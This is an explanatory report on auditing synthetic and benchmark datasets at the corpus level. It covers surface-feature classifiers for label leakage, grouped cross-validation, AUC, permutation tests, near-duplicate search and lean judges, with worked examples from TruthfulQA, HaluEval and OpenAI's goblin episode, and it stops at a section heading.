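# Auditing synthetic datasets as a whole: surface-feature classifiers, near-duplicate detection and judges of slant

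## What does auditing a whole dataset show that checking single examples does not?

Synthetic data is data generated by a program rather than collected from the world by people. Today the program is usually a large language model, and its output is text, such as questions with answers, conversations, computer code, and short stories about people facing a choice. Developers use this text to train and test other language models. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the curation company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text for one family of models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text.

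Developers mostly check synthetic data one example at a time and throw out the bad ones. A corpus-level audit instead measures properties of the whole dataset, such as a link between the wording of the examples and their correct answers. A dataset can have a serious fault of this kind even if every example in it is sound, and a model trained on the dataset can learn the fault along with what the examples were meant to teach.

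### From prompt to dataset

The generator is the language model that writes the data, together with its prompts and settings. It usually starts from a seed (raw material such as a document, a topic or a job title) and writes a scenario, which is a single situation that the developer turns into one or more training or test examples. Scenarios that share a seed, a template or a plot form a scenario family. Because they are not independent, a hundred scenarios from one family hold less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Many examples also have a label, the answer or category that the dataset treats as correct, such as "true", "false" or "report it". A surface feature is any property of the text that a program can compute without understanding it, such as the number of words, the number of negations or whether a given word occurs.

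*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a current pipeline of this sort, built with NVIDIA's open-source tool. One of its uses was to produce data for training models to turn plain-language requests into database queries. For each record, the pipeline sampled an industry, a difficulty level, a linguistic style and several other attributes. The generator then wrote a request, a mock database and a query, in that order. A program checked that the query was valid in its dialect of SQL, and five language-model critics scored the result. The pipeline kept 96,500 of 300,000 candidates.

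*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the typical filtering stages in a data pipeline as near-duplicate removal, a perplexity filter (which discards text to which a reference model assigns low probability), format checks, and scoring by a judge or reward model. Only near-duplicate removal compares examples with each other, while the other stages assess each example separately.

Beyond filtering, the usual way to test a dataset is to train a model on it and see whether the model's benchmark scores go up. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, find that most evaluations test data indirectly in this way and that methods for examining the data directly remain underdeveloped. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, compared five types of machine-written data with human counterparts and found systematic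 differences, for instance in how the data represented minority opinions, even though the two appeared to perform equally well on benchmarks.

### Twelve scenarios and a deadline

In an invented example, a developer wants to teach a model when an employee should report a problem at work, and has a generator write twelve scenarios. In six of them, the right answer is "report it". For example, a technician copies last month's calibration readings to meet a shipping deadline, and a site manager signs off an untested sprinkler valve because the inspection deadline is tomorrow. In the other six, the right answer is "let it go". For example, one employee takes home a half-used notepad, and another leaves twenty minutes early with the manager's permission. Each scenario is plausible and correctly labeled, but all six "report it" scenarios mention a deadline and none of the others do.

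A generator can easily produce this fault, since a deadline is a natural motive for cutting corners. A model trained on the twelve examples can learn the rule the developer intended, or it can learn to report whenever the word "deadline" appears. Both rules fit all twelve examples, and nothing in the data favours the intended one. A model that learned the shortcut may later fail to report an accountant who embezzles with no deadline, or report a blameless colleague who misses a deadline for some slides. If the developer used the same generator to write the test set, testing may not reveal the problem, since the shortcut will probably score well there too.

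An example-level filter cannot catch this, and the reason has nothing to do with how good the filter is. Suppose the developer also had sound scenarios of the two missing kinds, serious wrongdoing without a deadline and trifles with one. The filter would pass those as well. The developer could then assemble either of these datasets:

| Kind of scenario | Leaky set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| "Report it", mentions a deadline | 6 | 3 |
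| "Report it", no deadline | 0 | 3 |
| "Let it go", mentions a deadline | 0 | 3 |
| "Let it go", no deadline | 6 | 3 |

The filter passes all twelve texts in both columns, so its output can't be used to tell the two datasets apart. They differ in the share of deadline texts labeled "report it", written P(report | deadline), which is 1 in the leaky set and 1/2 in the balanced one. Computing this share requires counts over the whole dataset.

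An attentive reader would probably notice a word repeated across twelve texts, but probably not a less conspicuous cue across twelve thousand. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HaluEval, a benchmark of true and hallucinated answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. An eleven-word answer is not suspicious in itself, so someone checking single examples could easily miss this difference.

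Coincidence can also produce such a link. If six of twelve texts mention a deadline and the labels have nothing to do with it, the chance that those six are exactly the "report it" texts is 1 in 924, because there are 924 ways to pick six texts from twelve. Such a match is rare for any one word, but texts contain so many words that in a small dataset some will match the labels by chance. The model learns from a cue in the same way whether it came from chance or from the generator's habits.

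### Filters that cause the fault

Filtering can also create a link between a feature and a label in data that had none. Suppose the developer starts with 100 scenarios of each of the four kinds, and a judge scores them for realism. The judge rates stories of wrongdoing as slightly more realistic with a deadline and stories about notepads as slightly more realistic without one, so it passes 60 of each of those two kinds and 30 of each of the other two. Of the 90 remaining texts with a deadline, 60 have the label "report it", compared with half before filtering, even though each rejection may have been reasonable.

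Greco and colleagues warn that generating examples and discarding some can skew what remains, and they recommend comparing the accepted records with the intended mix. This helps with attributes the designer chose to vary, such as industry or difficulty, because the pipeline records them for each example. The comparison would miss a skew in an attribute nobody thought of, such as deadlines.

Africa and Mani (2026) applied an extreme filter to restaurant reviews in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They kept a review only if it mentioned ambiance and was positive, or did not mention ambiance and was negative. This rule can be applied to one review at a time, and every review it keeps is fine on its own, but in the resulting dataset, mentioning ambiance perfectly predicts a positive review.

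Models do learn such links. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, on the same reviews with much the same filter. Reviews that mentioned ambiance all had scores of 3 or 4 out of 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. When tested on reviews with the link reversed, the model was less accurate than one trained on data without the link. The researchers had made the link easier to learn by adding tags to each prompt that named the review's topics, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much a hidden cue would reduce accuracy.

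A dataset can be faulty because it lacks a kind of example, which a filter that checks examples one at a time cannot detect. Africa and Mani also fine-tuned models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on about twenty arithmetic exchanges in which a user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. Each exchange is fine on its own, but models trained on them also confirmed wrong answers, because the data contained no case of a user being wrong. A given model may not show this effect, since Africa and Mani dropped training runs in which it did not appear.

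If every question in the training data has a confident answer, the model learns always to answer. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on models that learn from synthetic text alone, therefore made a fifth of its factual question-and-answer examples end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The right proportion has to be chosen for the dataset as a whole, and checking individual answers would not have led to it.

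*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the curator's intention as a common cause of the task in each example and the manner or persona used to carry it out. If the two always occur together, they are statistically indistinguishable within the dataset, so training has no basis for strengthening one without the other.

### OpenAI's goblins

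OpenAI found a fault that nobody had planted, unlike the deliberate ones in the experiments above. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company traced the habit.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked the team to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level did not look especially alarming at the time.

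GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise and another analysis. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and one of these, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. The models had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores a model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

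OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same relative proportion without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and describes a loop that could strengthen it. Training rewards a playful style, and some playful answers mention a creature, so the model mentions creatures more often. Some of its answers then go into the data for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers, and this reinforces the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further searching added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

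OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI gave Codex a stopgap instruction, quoted in the news site The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

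The rise in GPT-5.5 is consistent with the fine-tuning data having passed on the habit, but the faulty reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the creature examples. There is stronger evidence that the habit originated in the Nerdy reward.

No single answer was bad enough to raise an alarm. OpenAI wrote that one "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming, and no test score collapsed to reveal the problem. The reward signal judged answers one by one, much as a quality filter does, and gave higher scores to those with goblins. The team found the problem by comparing rates over many answers, before and after a launch, in Nerdy and elsewhere, and with and without the creature words. This also took some luck, because someone first had to think of counting goblins.

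### Three checks on the whole set

Three checks make the search more systematic. Each looks for a different fault.

| Check | Fault | Unit it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-feature classifier | Label leakage | A feature and the label, across all examples |
| Near-duplicate search | A few plots told many times | A pair of scenarios |
| Lean judges | Slant towards one side | The average lean of the texts |

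Label leakage means that a feature the task isn't meant to test, such as the deadline in the twelve scenarios, is enough to predict the labels. A surface-feature classifier is a simple model trained to predict the labels from surface features alone.

Near-duplicates are texts that repeat one another with small changes of wording, names or setting. Generators tend to produce them. *It's All Training* found that one large model settled into a narrow range of phrasings and formats, even with rotating instructions. Any one of these texts can be good, and the repetition is visible only when they are compared.

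The lean, or slant, of a text is which side it favours and how strongly, written as a signed number with zero for neutral. This report uses "lean judge" for a model, other than the generator, that is asked only which side a text favours. Suppose nearly all of a thousand short dialogues about rent control give the tenant slightly better arguments than the landlord. Each would pass as fair when checked alone, but their average lean would clearly favour the tenant.

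A dataset can fail one of these checks and pass the others. A search for near-duplicates would find nothing in the twelve workplace scenarios because their plots differ, and their average lean could be close to zero because they divide evenly between reporting and letting the matter go. Only a check for the link between the deadline and the label would reveal the problem.

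## How can a classifier show that surface features give away the labels?

Anyone who suspects that deadlines give away the labels in the twelve workplace scenarios can confirm it by counting. A surface-feature classifier helps when nobody knows which feature to suspect. The auditor computes a list of features for every text, trains the classifier on some of the texts, and measures how well it predicts the labels of the rest. If it does better than chance, the listed features give away some of the labels.

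### Labels from half the input

The method is older than machine-written datasets. In 2018, two groups used a version of it on natural language inference, a task in which a model gets two sentences and decides whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label.

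Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the labels right on SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

The cause was how people wrote the data. Crowd workers received a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many seem to have used whatever method was quickest. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation or mentioned a cat, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they used vaguer words, such as "animal" for "dog". For the third label, they often added a purpose, which also made those sentences longer. The worked example in the instructions did several of these things, so workers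 may have picked up some of their habits from it. Examples in a generator's prompt could have the same effect.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those, it reached 86.6%, above the best published result for models that had both sentences (80.6%). It did no better than guessing the most common label on the other four, so datasets for this task don't have to give away their labels this way.

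Gururangan and colleagues also tested ordinary models, which get both sentences, on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the full test set to 72.7% on these examples. The drop is large, but some of these examples may simply be harder, so it doesn't measure exactly how much the models relied on the cues.

### Six features of an answer

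Both 2018 classifiers used the words of the hypothesis, and words carry content as well as style. Namjoo and colleagues designed their audit, published in September 2026, to exclude almost all content. They mainly audited TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. In its current form, it has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the model under test has to pick the true one. The audit discards the questions and describes each of the 1,580 answers by six numbers, a feature set called SURFACE6.

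Take an invented question: does reading in dim light damage your eyes? The six features of two possible answers are:

| Feature | True: "No, there is probably no lasting harm from reading in dim light." | False: "Reading in dim light damages your eyes." |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a negation (1 = yes) | 1 | 0 |
| Number of negations | 2 | 0 |
| Hedges per word | 0.08 | 0 |
| Number of words | 12 | 7 |
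| Average word length | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Distinct words divided by all words | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The first three come from fixed word lists. The negation list has 14 entries, including "no", "nothing" and "can't", and the hedge list includes "probably", "often" and "might". In TruthfulQA itself, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. True answers contain 0.52 negations on average, and false ones 0.15. True and false answers are similar in length, at 9.4 and 8.6 words respectively.

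None of these numbers contains any information about eyes or light. If the auditors had used embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes from the meaning of a text, a good score could have reflected factual knowledge, which TruthfulQA is supposed to reward.

### Training the classifier

The auditor first standardises each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a value of 2 always means two standard deviations above average. Hedges per word vary by a few hundredths and word counts by several words, so without this step the hedge feature would need a very large weight to have any influence. The usual fitting procedure penalises large weights, so it would reduce the hedge feature's influence simply because of its units.

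The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each standardised feature z by a weight β, adds the results to a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + β₁z₁ + … + β₆z₆))

If the weight on the number of negations were 0.7 and the constant zero, an answer two standard deviations above average in negations and average in everything else would get a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.4), or about 0.80. Fitting means choosing the weights that give the known labels the highest probability, less the penalty. A more powerful model might find more patterns, but this one fits only seven numbers to 1,580 answers, so it is unlikely to memorise them. Its weights also show which features it used.

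The auditor then cross-validates the classifier by dividing the data into five parts (folds), training on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating this until every answer has a score from a classifier that did not train on it. Scoring the training data would make the classifier look more accurate than it is, particularly with a long list of features, because some will match the labels by coincidence.

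The averages and standard deviations should also come from the four training folds only. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) lists normalising the whole dataset before the split as a common cause of inflated scores. The difference should be tiny with six features and 1,580 answers, but it can matter more with thousands of word frequencies and few texts.

### Keeping pairs together

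Namjoo and colleagues always put both answers to a question in the same fold, which is called grouped cross-validation. Skipping this grouping can raise or lower the classifier's score.

The familiar error is to overestimate accuracy. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with scans of both eyes from each patient. Accuracy was 95.0% when a patient's two eyes could fall on different sides of the split, but 81.5% when they were kept together. A classifier can do well on the second eye by recognising the patient from the first, which would not help with new patients. Scenario families carry the same risk. If a generator wrote twenty versions of one embezzlement story, all labeled "report it", and sixteen of them are in the training folds, a classifier can label the other four by recognising the story. The auditor would then report that surface features give away the labels when they may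 not.

In TruthfulQA the two members of a pair have opposite labels, which reverses the error. Suppose the true answer about dim light is in a training fold and the false one is in the test fold. A classifier that can recognise the topic has learned that an answer about dim light is true, so it labels the false answer true as well. Across many split pairs it could score below 50%, which could hide a real leak. Six numbers are probably too few to identify a topic, so this would affect SURFACE6 little, but it could greatly affect an audit that uses word counts.

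Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits doesn't help, because every split has the same flaw. Baygin and colleagues point out that the result may look stable while measuring the wrong thing. For synthetic scenarios, the group should be the whole scenario family. If the pipeline did not record the families, the auditor has to identify them first.

### AUC

The classifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Accuracy is the share of answers on the correct side of a cut-off, usually 0.5. The AUC (area under the curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive example, here a true answer, gets a higher score than a random negative one:

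AUC = (comparisons won + half the ties) / (number of true answers × number of false answers)

Suppose three true answers score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Comparing each true answer with each false one makes nine pairs. The first true answer scores higher than all three false ones, and the other two each score higher than two, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Accuracy with a cutoff of 0.5 is 4/6, because the true answer at 0.4 and the false one at 0.7 are misclassified.

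On TruthfulQA, a classifier using the six features had an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUC of 0.715. This AUC means that the classifier scores a random true answer higher than a random false answer, usually from a different question, about 71.5% of the time.

Namjoo and colleagues note that 68.9% was above the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026, which was 66.9%. They add that these are different measurements, since the leaderboard's models saw the questions. The comparison shows that a score in that range is possible without seeing the question, but it doesn't show that any of those models used the shortcut.

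### Could it be chance?

Even if the labels had nothing to do with the features, the AUC would rarely be exactly 0.5. A permutation test measures how far from 0.5 it would fall by chance. For each pair of answers, a program swaps the two labels with 50% probability. It then reruns the whole audit with the same texts and features. Any link between features and labels in the new data is a coincidence.

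Namjoo and colleagues did this 10,000 times for TruthfulQA. The shuffled datasets had an average AUC of 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the real value of 0.715 is about 13 standard deviations higher. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs with an AUC at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

None of the 10,000 runs reached 0.715, so p = (0 + 1)/(10,000 + 1), or about 0.0001. Adding one to the numerator and denominator prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of runs could justify.

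The swap stays inside the pair because every pair in TruthfulQA has one true and one false answer. Shuffling all 1,580 labels freely would produce pairs with two true answers, so the real data would be compared with datasets of a different design. The researchers did shuffle labels freely for datasets without this structure. If all members of a scenario family share a label, swapping inside the family would change nothing, so the auditor should shuffle labels between whole families.

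Running an ordinary significance test on the five fold scores would be quicker but invalid, because the scores are not independent. Each classifier trains on four of the five folds, so any two classifiers share three training folds. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* attributes an excess of false positives in that field to this problem.

The permutation test checks whether there is a leak, and a cluster bootstrap gives a range for its size. A program draws 790 pairs at random from the 790, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the AUC on the pairs drawn, then repeats the draw and the computation many times. The middle 95% of the AUCs is the confidence interval, which for TruthfulQA runs from 0.688 to 0.738.

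The program draws pairs (the "clusters") because single answers are not independent. When members of a family share a label, drawing single texts would make the interval too narrow. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, where the sample size for a claim about new people is 30.

### Which feature gives the labels away?

To find the source of the leak, Namjoo and colleagues removed features and reran the audit.

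| Left out | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.715 | 0.689 |
| Opening negation | 0.714 | 0.689 |
| Number of negations | 0.641 | 0.625 |
| Hedges per word | 0.707 | 0.680 |
| Number of words | 0.709 | 0.684 |
| Average word length | 0.690 | 0.688 |
| Distinct-word ratio | 0.718 | 0.689 |
| Both negation features | 0.592 | 0.582 |
| Word count, word length and distinct-word ratio | 0.674 | 0.685 |

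Removing the opening-negation feature alone barely affects the classifier, even though opening negations are four times as common in true answers as in false ones. This is because an answer that opens with "No" also has at least one negation in its count. Removing both features lowers the AUC to 0.592, a larger drop than the two separate drops combined. Overlapping features can hide each other's effects in this way, so an auditor should remove whole groups of features as well as single ones.

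Differences in AUC of 0.005 or less in the table are not meaningful. The researchers divided the data into folds in ten different ways, and that alone made the AUC vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.003.

Namjoo and colleagues also removed the negation words from the list one at a time. Removing "no", which occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, had the largest effect, lowering the AUC to 0.660. "Nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. This makes sense in a benchmark about misconceptions, where the right answer to "what happens if you do this?" is often that nothing happens. They accept that a negative answer is often natural here, and object only to how much it reveals about the label.

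Other surface features also leak information about the labels. Without either negation feature, the classifier's AUC is 0.592, still more than six standard deviations above what shuffled labels give.

### The same audit on other datasets

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six features on thirteen other benchmarks, using only part of each input, such as the hypothesis in language inference or the claim in fact-checking.

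| Dataset | Subject | Texts | Accuracy | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Hallucinated answers | 20,000 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.970–0.975 |
| MedHallu | Hallucinated medical answers | 20,000 | 0.742 | 0.821 | 0.816–0.826 |
| TruthfulQA | Misconceptions | 1,580 | 0.689 | 0.715 | 0.688–0.738 |
| MultiNLI | Language inference | 6,692 | 0.622 | 0.641 | 0.628–0.655 |
| SNLI | Language inference | 6,607 | 0.558 | 0.591 | 0.578–0.605 |
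| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 4,848 | 0.605 | 0.588 | 0.574–0.601 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Hallucinated sentences | 1,908 | 0.727 | 0.580 | 0.547–0.613 |
| FEVER | Fact-checking | 13,332 | 0.548 | 0.578 | 0.568–0.587 |
| ANLI | Language inference | 2,132 | 0.530 | 0.559 | 0.534–0.584 |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 54,012 | 0.583 | 0.550 | 0.548–0.552 |
| OpenBookQA | Science questions | 2,000 | 0.750 | 0.542 | 0.529–0.554 |
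| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 3,270 | 0.618 | 0.525 | 0.505–0.546 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 3,676 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.501–0.515 |
| RTE | Language inference | 277 | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.435–0.571 |

In the two leakiest datasets, a language model wrote the false answers and people had written the true ones. In SelfCheckGPT, one model wrote both the accurate and the inaccurate sentences, and the AUC is only 0.580. People wrote most of the other datasets. There are too few machine-written datasets here to establish a firm rule, but it would make sense for the leak to be worst when the two labels come from different writers, because any habit that separates the writers then also separates the labels.

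In *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an answer's length can give away its label. Li and colleagues took questions with correct answers from an existing dataset and had ChatGPT write a false answer to each. The correct answers were very short, such as the name of a road. They evidently foresaw a problem with length, because they told ChatGPT in the prompt that the false answer "can only have about 5 more words" than the right one. But five extra words are enough to give away the false answer when the right one has only two or three, and the average gap in the finished dataset is about nine. ChatGPT also chose the more plausible of two false answers to each question, but this couldn't remove the difference in length when both were long.

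*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had already documented the difference in length. In the audit by Namjoo and colleagues, that difference accounts for nearly all of the classifier's performance, since the AUC drops from 0.973 to 0.544 without the three features for word count, word length and distinct words. MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a medical paper with a false answer written by a model. There, word count alone reaches an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.821 for all the features, so the model's answers must differ from the researchers' in other ways too.

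A leak can also spread when one dataset reuses another's examples. HaluBench, a later benchmark for detecting hallucinations, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from HaluEval QA. On those examples, the six features reach an AUC of 0.971.

That is a problem for Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), who tested 22 hallucination detection methods in *PARALLAX* and tried to separate real detection from flaws in the benchmarks. Their control compared the wording of the false answer with that of the reference answer. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval but only about 0.5 on HaluBench, so they treated HaluBench as free of the problem. Classifiers trained on a model's internal states reached an AUC of about 0.91 on HaluBench, which they took as evidence of real detection. But their control does not measure length. If their 500 examples were drawn evenly from the benchmark, about two-thirds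 were HaluEval answers, whose length nearly gives away the label. Some of the 0.91 may therefore come from length. Running a word-count baseline on the same 500 examples would be a quick way to check.

### Why accuracy can mislead

In the table, OpenBookQA has the second-highest accuracy, after HaluEval, but one of the lowest AUCs. Each of its questions has one right answer and three wrong ones, so a classifier that calls every answer wrong is right 75% of the time, which matches the audit's accuracy of 0.750. Class imbalance also explains SelfCheckGPT's accuracy of 0.727.

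BoolQ is an even clearer case. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the three length-related features, the AUC fell from 0.525 to 0.500, the level of random guessing, while accuracy rose slightly, from 0.618 to 0.621. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have thought the classifier worked equally well both times, even though it had lost the little signal it had.

The AUC avoids this because it compares one positive example with one negative example at a time. More wrong answers of the same kind add comparisons without changing the share in which the right answer scores higher. Accuracy is fine for a dataset with classes of equal size, such as TruthfulQA. For any other dataset, an auditor who reports accuracy should also report the share of the most common label.

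The intervals also matter at the bottom of the table. PIQA's AUC of 0.509 has a p-value of 0.021, which is conventionally significant, but one such value among fourteen tests is unsurprising, and a leak of that size would hardly matter. RTE's AUC is exactly 0.500, but with only 277 texts, its interval reaches 0.571, so the audit could have missed a leak as large as ANLI's.

### Choosing features for longer texts

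SURFACE6 suits answers of about ten words. In a scenario of several hundred words, one opening negation is unlikely to matter, and cues can appear in many more places. Namjoo and colleagues themselves suggest designing features for each dataset. A sensible start is to list everything the pipeline might have done differently for the two labels, then choose a measure that would detect each difference.

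Any list of surface features should include length, measured in words, sentences and paragraphs. The dataset in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) has families of responses to the same prompt, written at five levels from cold to warm. The warmest response was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of families. A classifier using seven simple counts, including words, punctuation and pronouns such as "you", identified the level correctly 43.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common levels. Using word count alone, accuracy was only 23.6%. Some of the seven-count classifier's accuracy may be legitimate, though, because warm replies might naturally use "you" more often.

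Formatting can give away the labels without readers noticing it. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten datasets that mix human and machine-written scientific texts, using 27 features that ignore the words themselves, such as the rates of digits, capitals and line breaks. On three sets of paper abstracts, four of these features (line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes) separated the human ones from the machine-written ones with an AUC of 0.943 to 0.997. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while most of the machine-written ones were a single block of text.

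In one of those sets, the rule "contains a double space" was 99% accurate, while document length had an AUC of 0.503, close to chance. An auditor who checked only length would have missed the problem. The auditor needs to compute such features on the raw text, before any clean-up. Whether they matter depends on the model being trained, because some tokenizers, which split text into the units a model processes, discard extra spaces.

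In texts longer than a short answer, the position of the key fact can give away the label. A generator might reveal serious wrongdoing in the last paragraph, as a twist, but mention something minor, such as a borrowed notepad, in the first. The feature is the sentence number of the key fact divided by the total number of sentences. A program can't find that sentence without understanding the text, so it is best to have the generator mark it while writing.

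*Bad Genius* (2026) describes how to balance this kind of feature in advance. In its tasks, a system must find two evidence documents among ten distractors. The documents vary in file name, folder depth, search rank, position of the relevant record, and format. In the balanced version, one evidence document and five distractors share one setting of all five features, and the other evidence document and five distractors have the opposite setting. No feature or combination of features then predicts which documents hold the evidence. Auditors also need to check combinations, because logistic regression adds up separate contributions and will miss a cue such as "short and with a deadline" unless that combination is added as its own feature.

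A classifier can have a yes/no feature for each name, company and job title that occurs often enough. If a generator tends to give embezzlers a certain surname, that surname gives away the label. Names are worth checking because they almost never have a legitimate connection with the answer. The same is true of metadata. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular corpus of real and fake news and found that the "subject" field alone separated the two perfectly, because the real and fake articles had no subjects in common. The name of one news agency appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones.

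Hedges and negations carry over from SURFACE6, preferably as rates per hundred words so that they don't just measure length again.

The broadest option is to count every word. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the fewer texts it occurs in. Word counts would expose the deadlines in the workplace scenarios even if nobody had thought to look for them, but they also reflect content. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier separated sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear, from other responses with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97. This isn't necessarily a fault in the data, because it is hard to flatter someone without using flattering words, just as "embezzled" ought to predict "report it" in the workplace scenarios.

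A high score from word counts is therefore a reason to look at which words produced it. To find them, Poliak and colleagues computed the share of each word's occurrences that fall under one label, much like P(report | deadline) in the workplace scenarios. A person then has to decide whether each of the words with the highest shares belongs to the task. Sometimes the high score doesn't come from a few identifiable words. The two kinds of news article differed in style throughout, and the classifier still had an F1 score of 0.926 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect) even after Verma had removed the obvious leaks and deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words.

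Training one classifier on the word counts and another on the short list of features is safer than combining them. In a combined classifier, the content words alone can produce a high score, so the score doesn't show whether length or formatting also gives away the labels.

The auditor should fix the list of features before checking how they relate to the labels. Someone who tries two hundred features on the whole dataset, keeps the best ten and then cross-validates those ten will probably find a leak even in random data, because the selection already used the test folds. Baygin and colleagues count this among the worst sources of false success. An auditor who wants to select features by how well they predict the labels has to repeat the selection within each set of training folds, and do the same in every run of the permutation test.

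## What does the classifier's score prove, and how can a leak be repaired?

An AUC near 0.5 means only that one classifier could not predict the labels from one list of features. An AUC well above 0.5 means it could, but the dataset may still be sound. Either result needs interpretation before anyone declares the dataset clean or deletes a large part of it.

### Cues that neither half contains

Most of the classifiers described so far use only part of each example, such as an answer without its question. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two datasets that pass this kind of test but are trivial to solve.

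For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" then occurs once under each label, so a classifier that reads only hypotheses can't be right more than a third of the time. A model that also reads the premise can label every example correctly.

A classifier that reads only premises would catch this at once, so in the second dataset neither sentence is enough. Every premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, every hypothesis contains B, D or F, and the two code words together determine the label:

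| Premise | Hypothesis with B | Hypothesis with D | Hypothesis with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and column contains all three labels, so one code word alone leaves the labels equally likely. A model that reads both sentences only has to learn nine combinations.

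SNLI itself has a milder version of the problem. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the first classifier's errors. In one example that the first classifier got wrong, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise's last noun is "camera". With that noun, the classifier correctly chose "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in SNLI's captions tend to be smiling.

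An auditor can cover some of these cues by adding features that compare the two parts, such as the share of an answer's words that also appear in the question, but no list of features will cover them all. As Feng and colleagues point out, anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

### Form or knowledge?

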